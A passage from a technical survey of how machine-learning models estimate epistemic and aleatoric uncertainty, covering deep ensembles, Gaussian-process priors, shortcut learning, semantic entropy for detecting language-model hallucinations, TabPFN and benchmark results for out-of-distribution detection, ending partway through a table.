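Young's experiment on this problem used ensembles of eight small networks. Each network received 12 labels from region A and had to predict a label in region B. The training examples came from a stream of simulated tasks, each with a new hidden bit. Because the 12 labels contain no information about the bit, always predicting one half gives the lowest possible average log loss, 0.693, compared with 1.204 for always predicting 0.9. Training therefore moves every network towards one half. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to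 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true value remained 0.368.

The early estimate was closer to the truth only by accident, because it reflected the networks' random starting weights. The final prediction is also well calibrated, since across many tasks the label is 1 in half the cases, so a calibration check would not reveal a problem.

Kirsch describes deep ensembles as approximate samples from the posterior, and expects the approximation to improve as the ensemble grows. In this experiment, a larger ensemble would only add more networks that predict one half. Young proves that the estimate goes to zero for an ensemble of any size if the networks can represent the best average prediction, only that prediction minimizes the loss, and training reaches it. These conditions suit networks trained on many simulated datasets, but not an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, where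 the loss may not constrain predictions in region B at all.

### Spread that comes from the starting weights

Young's other result covers linear models with more weights than training examples, where infinitely many weight settings fit the data perfectly. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because x₂ is zero in the example. For the new input (1, 1), each model in the ensemble predicts 3 plus its starting value of w₂. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the ensemble's variance at this input is α², which is 0.01 for α = 0.1 and 100 for α = 10.

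In general, training adjusts the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs. The ensemble's variance is α² times the squared length of the part of the new input that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ on each weight, the exact posterior variance is τ² times the same squared length. The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the exact value, and is correct only if the developer happened to choose α = τ. Young confirmed the formula for the ensemble's variance with ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The measured variances differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

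The formula assumes noise-free data and plain gradient descent. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which in the example would pull w₂ to zero in every model and eliminate the ensemble's variance. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in networks trained on handwritten digits. The corner pixels of these images are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss. Training with a penalty brings these weights close to zero, training without one leaves them at their starting values, and under the exact posterior they keep the spread they had under the prior. Three groups of networks, one from each method, could therefore fit the digits equally well but differ greatly in how much their members disagree about an image with bright corners.

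*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studied ensembles of models that compute random features of the input and train only the last layer of weights. When each model has more features than training examples, the ensemble's variance equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model. The variance then measures how much a larger model would change the prediction, which is not a standard measure of uncertainty. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is also proportional to the Bayesian posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so both rank unfamiliar inputs in the same order. The two variances differed substantially with ReLU features, which output zero for negative inputs and are common in deep learning.

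Even in the Gaussian case, the variance depends on the model, because its formula divides by the number of features minus the number of examples minus one. With six examples, going from 200 to 2,000 features makes the variance about ten times smaller, so this is another way disagreement can shrink as models grow.

### Where the "true" value comes from

Both of Young's results compare an ensemble with a "true" epistemic term, which depends on a prior the analyst supplied. In the noise-free example, this term is 0.693 nats because the prior gives both values of the bit equal probability. An analyst who gives one value a probability of 0.99 gets 0.056 nats, and one who is certain of the bit gets zero. Data usually reduce the influence of the prior, but here no amount of training data would bring these figures closer together. Anyone who rejects the prior can therefore reject the claim that the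 ensemble is wrong by a particular amount.

The objection does not affect the argument about definitions, because any prior that allows both values of the bit gives a positive term that more training data never reduce. The objection is also weak against the simulated experiment, because each task drew either value of its bit with equal probability. In that experiment, knowing the bit would reduce a forecaster's log loss by 0.368 nats on average, and an experimenter can measure this reduction.

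The objection holds for a single real dataset, which has no such frequencies. But that does not make the ensemble's number more objective, because the number depends on a distribution of starting weights. Developers generally choose this distribution to make training work, not to describe what they believe about unfamiliar inputs.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Real training data can also leave part of the problem unconstrained if they contain a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but not in use. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) tested how shortcuts affect the entropy decomposition. They sorted the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes, 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. In some versions, the colour of the whole image indicated the class, with red for 1–3, green for 4–6 and blue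 for 7–9. In others, only one pixel in the top left was coloured. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The main test used uncoloured zeros, a digit absent from the training data.

When all the training images were coloured, the three networks disagreed almost completely about the zeros. Each gave nearly all its probability to one class, usually a different class for each network, so the aleatoric term was close to zero and the epistemic estimate was close to its maximum of log 3, or 1.099 nats. When the networks were trained without a shortcut, both terms varied widely from image to image, and they disagreed completely about few of the zeros. The zeros were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the epistemic estimate depended on what the networks had learned to rely on as well as on how unfamiliar the image was.

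The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect. When it appeared in every training image, the networks first disagreed, then agreed again late in training, even though they had still never been trained on a zero. If disagreement had been used to flag unfamiliar images, longer training alone would have reduced the number of warnings.

The next table gives the ensembles' accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9 after 25 passes through the training data. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

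| Share of training images with the clue | Whole image coloured | One coloured pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

Without any shortcut, accuracy was 97%. A network that relies on colour has learned little about classifying uncoloured images, so its prediction for one may depend largely on its random starting weights, as in the linear model. The experiment did not test this explanation.

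Wimmer and colleagues think the results may reconcile the two views of epistemic uncertainty in the trick coin dispute. On this view, shortcuts produce conflict between confident hypotheses, while ordinary ignorance produces a more diffuse pattern. The evidence for this is limited. Their graphs show only the least confident fifth of the predictions, which makes disagreement look more common than it was. The five networks also could not all disagree with one another because there were only three classes, although the colour shortcut still caused strong conflict.

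They also warn that networks can all adopt the same shortcut and therefore agree. For example, networks that had all learned to rely on colour would probably place a red 7 in the class 1–3 with confidence, and the epistemic estimate would be close to zero.

### Priors over functions

D'Angelo and Henning show that exact Bayesian inference does not necessarily solve these problems. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, but those hypotheses may agree even where data are missing. Suppose there are only two candidate curves, which differ at every input, and the data come from one of them over a limited range. Enough data rule out the wrong curve, and the posterior then shows no disagreement anywhere, even at inputs far outside that range. In Young's example, the hypotheses agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere, so the disagreement never goes away. The prior determines the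 outcome in both cases, because it determines which combinations of behaviour inside and outside the range are possible.

This is easy to work out for Gaussian processes, because their posterior can be calculated exactly. The *kernel* is the function that sets how strongly the curve's values at two inputs vary together. If the prior variance is 1 everywhere, a single noise-free example reduces the variance at another input to 1 − k², where k is the kernel's value for the two inputs. The table compares a common smooth kernel, whose value falls as the inputs get farther apart, and a kernel for curves that repeat every 3 units.

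| Distance from the training example | Variance, smooth kernel | Variance, repeating kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.632 |
| 1.5 | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0 |

With the smooth kernel, uncertainty returns to its original level away from the data, so it can warn that an input is unfamiliar. With the repeating kernel, the prediction for an input 30 units away is as certain as the prediction for the training example. That certainty is justified if the curve really repeats. When D'Angelo and Henning fitted both kinds of prior to 35 noisy points from a sine curve, the repeating one had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029). They conclude that prior knowledge can improve predictions while making uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

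The prior of an ordinary neural network need not resemble either kernel. With the usual Gaussian prior on its weights, an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posterior for such networks on simple two-dimensional problems. In one, the training points formed two concentric rings, and ReLU networks lacked the desired high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. Long-run sampling of small finite networks gave similar patterns, so the cause was not a poor approximation to the posterior.

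*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports that ReLU classifiers gave extreme probabilities far from the training data, and that their estimated uncertainty there was low or zero regardless of the number of training examples. A Gaussian process classifier was uncertain there when trained on few examples and became less so with more. The paper suggests that ReLU networks may behave this way because they become linear far from the data. If one network gives a class a score of x and another gives it 2x, they assign it probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88 when x = 1. When x = 10, both probabilities exceed 0.9999, so they are almost equal even though the scores are further apart.

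Developers can choose a prior over functions directly and look for a distribution over weights that reproduces it. The methods that D'Angelo and Henning review do this only within a range of inputs that the developer specifies. Outside that range, the distribution over weights may imply a quite different prior over functions, so the developer has to know in advance where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

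A kernel that works well on simple problems may not help with images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to tell two digits apart, then used the posterior variance to detect images of the other eight. The smooth kernel scored between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on its length scale, and a ReLU network's kernel scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. For images of clothing, the ReLU kernel scored 0.995 and the smooth kernel at most 0.990. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images, and some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some test images of the two trained digits were. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares a new input with the training inputs. An ensemble can flag unfamiliar inputs only if its members respond to them differently,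 which developers have to check by experiment.

Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs can also make predictions worse. Under the exact posterior, the weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image remain random, so they add noise to the prediction when those pixels light up. The same happens with any combination of pixels that stays constant in training. On heavily pixelated photographs, a carefully sampled posterior was right 44% of the time and a single trained network 69%, although the posterior was more than five percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs. Izmailov and colleagues improved the posterior's accuracy on many kinds of altered images with a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The same prior should make the sampled networks agree more about images that differ from the training data in those directions,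 which would make disagreement a weaker sign that the images are unfamiliar.

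## Language models and predictors that learn in context

A language model writes text by computing a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, then picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a short, fixed list of labels, a language model has far too many possible answers to list.

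A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so an entropy over strings counts differences in wording as uncertainty. When a model has billions of weights, the usual approximations to the posterior over weights require too much computation for most developers, so most methods work with a single model. The prompt can also contain evidence, such as a document or a few worked examples, which changes the model's predictions without changing any weights.

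### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) takes the entropy over meanings, so that different wordings of the same answer count as one. In its example, a model names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two that mean Paris lowers it to 0.33 nats.

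In practice, the method estimates this entropy from a sample of answers:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

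The simplest version uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with different wording each time:

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.898 nats. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give log 10, or 2.303 nats, whatever the answers meant. The full version weights the answers by their token probabilities and adjusts for length, because longer answers have lower probabilities.

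Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on six models and five question sets, with ten answers per question. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The grouping sometimes failed, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" for the launch date of a television service, which made consistent answers look uncertain.

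### When a model repeats a false answer

The semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers are "Sydney", just as it is if all ten are "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

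Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Kuhn and colleagues treat predictive entropy as total uncertainty, while *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as the aleatoric term. For a single model, total and aleatoric uncertainty are equal because the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) instead describes the spread of answers to a hard question as epistemic, because it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Semantic entropy does not distinguish between a question with several good answers and one whose right answer the model has not learned.

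Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, defined as wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The paper reports inconsistent counts (the increase for Qwen3-8B is 35-fold in one place and 10-fold in another), but all of them show a large rise.

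They also followed one version of Llama 3.1 8B through its training. The number of near-certain errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning. Near-certain correct answers became more common too, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose less steeply, from about 4% to 13%.

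When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to questions with near-certain errors, the same false answer recurred in about 68% of cases. Semantic entropy scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers for the base models but only 0.51 for the tuned ones. The low score for tuned models is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, which also came from models tuned for chat or instructions. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues focused on near-certain errors, where low entropy is almost guaranteed, and sampled with less randomness, which makes answers vary less.

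In a long answer, the model's earlier sentences become part of its input. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run, and the later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones. An invented fact in the text can make further inventions more predictable, so semantic entropy is less likely to flag them.

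### Adapters and comparisons between models

Developers can estimate an epistemic term by applying the usual approximations to a small part of the model, such as an adapter. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. The common low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, developers train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They can train an ensemble of adapters or fit a Laplace approximation around a single one.

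*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that adapter ensembles improved calibration but required a lot of computation. In their emotion experiment, Inoshita and Ueno sampled an even smaller part, a final layer of 21,532 weights. The sampler's predictions were closer to the distribution of human annotators' votes (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.490 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1) than those of an ensemble (0.528) or dropout (0.538). But this comparison tests how well the average prediction reflects human disagreement, not whether the epistemic estimate reflects missing knowledge.

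All the members of an adapter ensemble also share the original model. If that model has learned a false fact, they may all repeat it. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore compare models from different developers, using a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning:

aleatoric = 1 − average similarity between two answers from the same model

total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models

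epistemic = total − aleatoric

Suppose the similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers "Sydney" has an aleatoric value of 0. If three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney", the total is 0.75, all of it epistemic. If all four others always answer "Sydney", the epistemic value is 0, and the measure does not detect the error.

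The main experiment tested five models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on ten tasks. It compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one, so both methods used ten answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, adding the epistemic part raised the score for detecting wrong answers by 0.15. On short factual questions, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric values, wrong answers had higher epistemic values than right ones, so the method found some of the errors that repeated sampling misses.

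Unlike mutual information, this epistemic value can be negative. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, its aleatoric value is 0.48. If every other model always answers A, the total is 0.40, so the epistemic value is −0.08. The method was also less useful for summaries, because models can write different but equally good ones. The result depends on which models the developer includes, and models trained on similar data may share errors.

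### Changing the prompt

A single model can also be compared with itself under different prompts. If c is a clarification of the question, the expected reduction in entropy is

H(answer | question) − E_c[H(answer | question, c)]

This is the formula for the epistemic term, with a clarification in place of the hypothesis. Suppose a model is asked who won "the championship" in 2024, and half its answers name a football team and half a basketball team. If specifying the sport makes the answer certain, entropy falls by 0.693 nats. If the sport was already clear and the answers are split between two teams in that sport, a clarification does not reduce the entropy.

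Hou and colleagues used this difference in 2024 and called it aleatoric, because the ambiguity is in the question. Ling and colleagues did the same with different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and called the remaining entropy epistemic. This reverses the usual labels. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues object that uncertainty a user can remove by answering a question should not count as irreducible.

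The difference can also overestimate or underestimate ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that a model without the relevant knowledge may answer equivalent clarifications differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Different interpretations can also lead to the same answer, which hides real ambiguity. The paper proposes measuring the variation among the interpretations instead, which also removes the need to answer each one.

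Ordinary uncertainty scores have a similar weakness. In tests of Gemma 3 12B, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that ambiguous questions had lower scores than questions the model got wrong, because the model tended to settle on one interpretation. Questions with several correct answers had higher scores, even when the model answered correctly. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, cites evidence that total-uncertainty scores perform much worse when questions are ambiguous.

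Another method asks a model the same question repeatedly and includes its earlier answers in each new prompt. With the coin of unknown bias, for example, one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, and the mutual information between the two tosses is 0.057 nats, compared with zero for a coin known to be fair. Dependence between successive outcomes therefore indicates uncertainty about the coin, although here it captures less than a third of the epistemic term of 0.193 nats.

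Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the reported gains were mainly on questions with several correct answers, with little benefit on ordinary questions with one. A language model may also repeat an earlier answer just because it is in the prompt, which would look like missing knowledge. And if the model gives the same false answer every time, there is no dependence to measure. (A related approach trains the model on pairs of answers.)

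### Uncertainty beyond the weights

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that defining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the weights is too narrow for systems that can ask questions and look things up. They propose that "epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty reducible via experimentation", where an experiment is anything that supplies information, such as a question to the user, a web search or a different set of examples in the prompt. Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic then depends on which experiments are available, much as Young's definition depends on which data someone can collect.

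A system that can estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty can choose between asking the user, searching and declining, whereas a single uncertainty score mostly helps it decide whether to answer. But someone has to list the possible experiments in advance and predict their results. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest simulating some results with the language model itself, and acknowledge that this is not always reliable.

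They also write that the contributions of independent sources of uncertainty add up, which is not true in general. Suppose one city won the men's football and women's basketball championships, and another won the women's football and men's basketball. A user asks which city won "the championship" and is equally likely to mean any of the four. Learning only the sport, or only whether it was the men's or women's competition, leaves the two cities equally likely, but learning both determines the answer. Neither fact reduces the uncertainty on its own, while together they reduce it by 0.693 nats, so testing one source at a time can miss uncertainty that resolving two together would remove.

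The broader definition also fails to solve the problem of repeated false answers. Like the epistemic term, the expected reduction cannot exceed the total entropy, which is zero for a model that always answers "Sydney". The expected reduction from a search is therefore zero, even though a search would correct the error.

### Recovering a posterior from successive predictions

Some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn to imitate Bayesian prediction directly. Developers draw a rule from a prior, use it to generate a dataset, and train the network to predict each label from the examples before it, repeating this for a huge number of datasets. The network minimizes its average log loss by outputting the posterior predictive distribution. TabPFN, a widely used network of this kind, takes a table of labelled examples as input and predicts the label of a new row without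 further training. But it outputs only the prediction averaged over the possible rules, so the entropy of its output is the total uncertainty, and it provides no predictions from individual rules to compare.

Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, recover the missing information from how the prediction changes as examples arrive. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at first, the predicted probability of heads after k tosses is (heads + 1)/(k + 2). For heads, heads, tails, heads, it changes as follows:

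| Toss k | Result | New prediction | Change Δ_k | k² × Δ_k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.667 | +0.167 | 0.028 |
| 2 | Heads | 0.750 | +0.083 | 0.028 |
| 3 | Tails | 0.600 | −0.150 | 0.203 |
| 4 | Heads | 0.667 | +0.067 | 0.071 |

After n examples, the estimated variance of the posterior is

(1/n²) × Σ_k k² × Δ_k²

In the table, this is 0.0206, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the exact posterior. The estimate generally improves with more tosses.

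The formula works because each toss changes the prediction by (result − previous prediction)/(k + 2), where the result is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Multiplying by k roughly cancels the division, leaving the prediction error. The average squared error approaches the variance of a single toss, and dividing it by n gives the variance of the estimated bias.

Fortini and colleagues give TabPFN the first row of the table, then the first two, and so on, and record its prediction for the same test input each time. The final prediction and the estimated variance define an approximate posterior over the label's probability. The label's entropy, averaged over this posterior, is the aleatoric term, and the rest of the total entropy is the epistemic estimate. The method doesn't need access to the network's weights.

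They tested the resulting intervals on five simulated problems with known probabilities. With 1,000 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true probability at least 98% of the time, and the 80% intervals did so 84% to 96% of the time, so both were wider than necessary. With 200 rows, coverage of the 95% intervals was 87% to 97%. The supporting theorem requires the predictions to stabilize, with little systematic drift. A small transformer trained on coin tosses appeared to meet these conditions, but Fortini and colleagues did not test them on TabPFN because random noise had made an earlier check of similar conditions inconclusive.

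### TabPFN far from its data

Epistemic uncertainty should be high for inputs far from the data. TabPFN's estimate was high there in a logistic regression problem with one input, but Fortini and colleagues found low estimates far from the data in two other standard test problems, one with two interlocking crescents of points and the other with a three-armed spiral. In those regions, TabPFN's predictions reverted to equal probabilities for all the classes, which is maximum entropy, and the calculation attributed most of this uncertainty to noise.

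If the prediction for a distant input stays at one half as the number of rows grows from ten to a hundred, every change in the formula is zero, and so is the epistemic estimate. A perfect Bayesian predictor would also give an estimate of zero in Young's hidden-bit example, so the method would classify 0.693 nats of uncertainty as aleatoric, although mutual information counts them as epistemic. The method measures how much additional rows from the same source would change the prediction, and it treats any uncertainty those rows cannot resolve as noise.

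Gaps within the range of the data caused less trouble. In six of seven simulated problems with the middle of the range left out, the intervals clearly widened there. Fortini and colleagues suggest that low estimates far from the data could be useful in a search for new molecules, because they would discourage the search from moving too far from molecules known to be stable. But someone who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs would have to use the total uncertainty, which was high far from the crescents and the spiral.

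## How the uncertainty terms perform in practice

Nobody can observe epistemic uncertainty on real data, because that would require knowing the true label distribution for every input. Researchers therefore usually judge an estimate by how well it helps them make decisions, such as whether to trust a prediction or which example to label next. A method that does well at one of these tasks can do badly at another.

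### Tasks and scores

In *out-of-distribution detection*, a detector flags inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The ROC curve plots, at every threshold, the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches against the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. If three familiar images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.5, the unfamiliar image has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

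In *selective prediction*, the model declines to answer when it is most uncertain. A common score computes the average loss on the answered inputs, then averages that over every possible share of inputs answered. Suppose three inputs have expected losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Answering them in that order gives average losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, for a score of 0.233. The reverse order gives 0.583.

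In active learning, researchers usually average the retrained model's test accuracy over successive rounds of labelling. For calibration, the *expected calibration error* is found by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model classifies 100 images with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and classifies another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the error is 0.05.

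*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) works out the best possible score for each ranking task. It also adds a new task, finding the inputs with the highest *excess risk*, which is the model's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction.

| Task | Best possible score for an input |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much more probable the input is under the unfamiliar source than under the training source |
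| Selective prediction | The model's expected loss on the input |
| Active learning, one label at a time | The expected fall in the retrained model's loss over all test inputs |
| Finding excess risk | The model's excess risk on the input |

With an exact posterior, the epistemic term equals the expected excess risk under log loss. It is therefore suited to estimating excess risk, a task that benchmarks rarely include because most datasets have only one label per input.

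### Whether the two terms separate

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so their entropy can be split into aleatoric and epistemic estimates. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates rank the images identically.

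Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic terms is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data, so a network's epistemic uncertainty about them is also higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest to the decomposition. Neither term can exceed the total entropy, so both are low for easy images, which also contributes to the correlation.

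One pair of scores, however, was only weakly correlated. Scores from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the uncertainty of a plain network.

Two benchmarks from 2026 give reason to doubt that a high correlation between the two estimates is a fault. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and treated the annotators' label frequencies as the truth. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true excess risk had a correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates of the two would also be strongly correlated. On eight other image datasets, known together as DCIC, the correlation was at most 0.62.

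In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created regression problems for which they could calculate the right answer. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, drew a function from a known prior and used it to generate outputs with known noise. They then conditioned the same prior on the training examples to get a correctly specified posterior. They created 312 tasks by varying the prior, the noise and the coverage of the training data.

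The true posterior variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between their estimates was 0.36 for a deep ensemble and 0.50 for Monte Carlo dropout, both close to the true value, and it was 1.00 for one boosted-tree method. For most methods, the two estimates were much less entangled than in the ImageNet results. But total entropy limits both terms in classification, and variances have no such shared limit, so these results do not overturn the classification results.

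Tests on medical images give more support to the decomposition. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods for representing noise and model uncertainty, using networks that label every pixel of lung scans, throat tumour scans or retinal photographs. In most cases, the measure that theory recommends did best: the epistemic estimate for detecting unfamiliar images, the aleatoric estimate for predicting where experts disagreed, and the total for calibration. Ensembles did best overall.

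The average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one for every combination that represented model uncertainty, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric estimate. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding it did not help.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The segmentation results favour the epistemic estimate for detecting unfamiliar images. Most of these were test images with added blur, noise or other artificial changes, while the unfamiliar retinal photographs came from different cameras. The result also depended on how the researchers combined the pixels' uncertainties into one score. Larger segmented areas tend to have more total uncertainty, so a simple average could flag every large lung nodule as unfamiliar. The researchers avoided this by dividing the score by the length of the predicted border.

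*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* compares three epistemic measures, and mutual information detected unfamiliar images best. With an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on images of house numbers was 0.872, compared with 0.868 for the squared-error measure and 0.776 for the zero-one-loss measure. With dropout on an ImageNet classifier, mutual information's lead over the squared-error measure was much larger, at 0.969 to 0.580. These comparisons leave out total uncertainty and softmax confidence, so they do not show that separating out the epistemic part helps.

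Mucsányi and colleagues did include such scores, and their results are less favourable. For unfamiliar inputs, they used ImageNet photographs artificially corrupted at the second of five severity levels, which reduced accuracy by 27%. They tried up to fourteen ways of turning each method's predictions into one number, and disagreement was often not the best. A shallow ensemble (one network with several output layers) was the best detector among the methods that produce a distribution over predictions. When they replaced its best score with the epistemic estimate from the entropy split, the ensemble did no better than a plain network.

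Kirchhof and colleagues conclude from this benchmark that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones. This is consistent with the EfficientNet experiments described earlier, in which the aleatoric term often did better on classes left out of training.

Specialised detectors were not reliably better. The Mahalanobis method ranked first, but its developers' procedure uses examples of unfamiliar inputs, and here those examples were corrupted to the same level as the test images. Its advantage disappeared at the next corruption level. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which estimates how densely the training data cover the area around an image's features, ranked last with an AUROC of 0.675, but Gillis and Trappenberg place it in the top tier for detection. The type of test may explain the difference, since a blurred photograph of a dog is unfamiliar in a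 different way from an object of a new class.

Wizgall and colleagues showed how much the type of shift matters. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines from chemical measurements, then used red wines, whose measurements are generally far from those of white wines, as the unfamiliar inputs. They then repeated the test with red and white wines that were equally far from the training data but differed in their combinations of features.

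| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

When red and white wines differed in distance, almost any method that responds to distance could detect the red ones. At equal distance, the ensemble detected red wines best, although the Gaussian process had been far better at estimating the true epistemic uncertainty for white wines. A classifier trained on both colours could still tell them apart easily (last row).

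### Why detection does not measure ignorance

A perfect detector needs only the probabilities of the inputs, not the labels. Suppose a new scanner prints a different logo in the corner of each image. A detector could identify every new scan from the logo, even if the diagnosis network ignores that corner and predicts as well as before. The network may also have a high excess risk for a rare disease, but a perfect detector would not flag those scans if the disease occurs in the training data.

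A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve the problem, because the classifier's training never required it to recognise other objects.

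Paplhám and colleagues measured how much this mismatch affects comparisons between methods. They ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified the true excess risk, then compared that ranking with the rankings from the other tasks. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The DCIC row gives medians for the five datasets where the excess-risk ranking was stable between training runs. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with several people's guesses of the subject's age.

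| Dataset | Detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 similar images, 0.04 very different ones | 0.18 | 0.96 |
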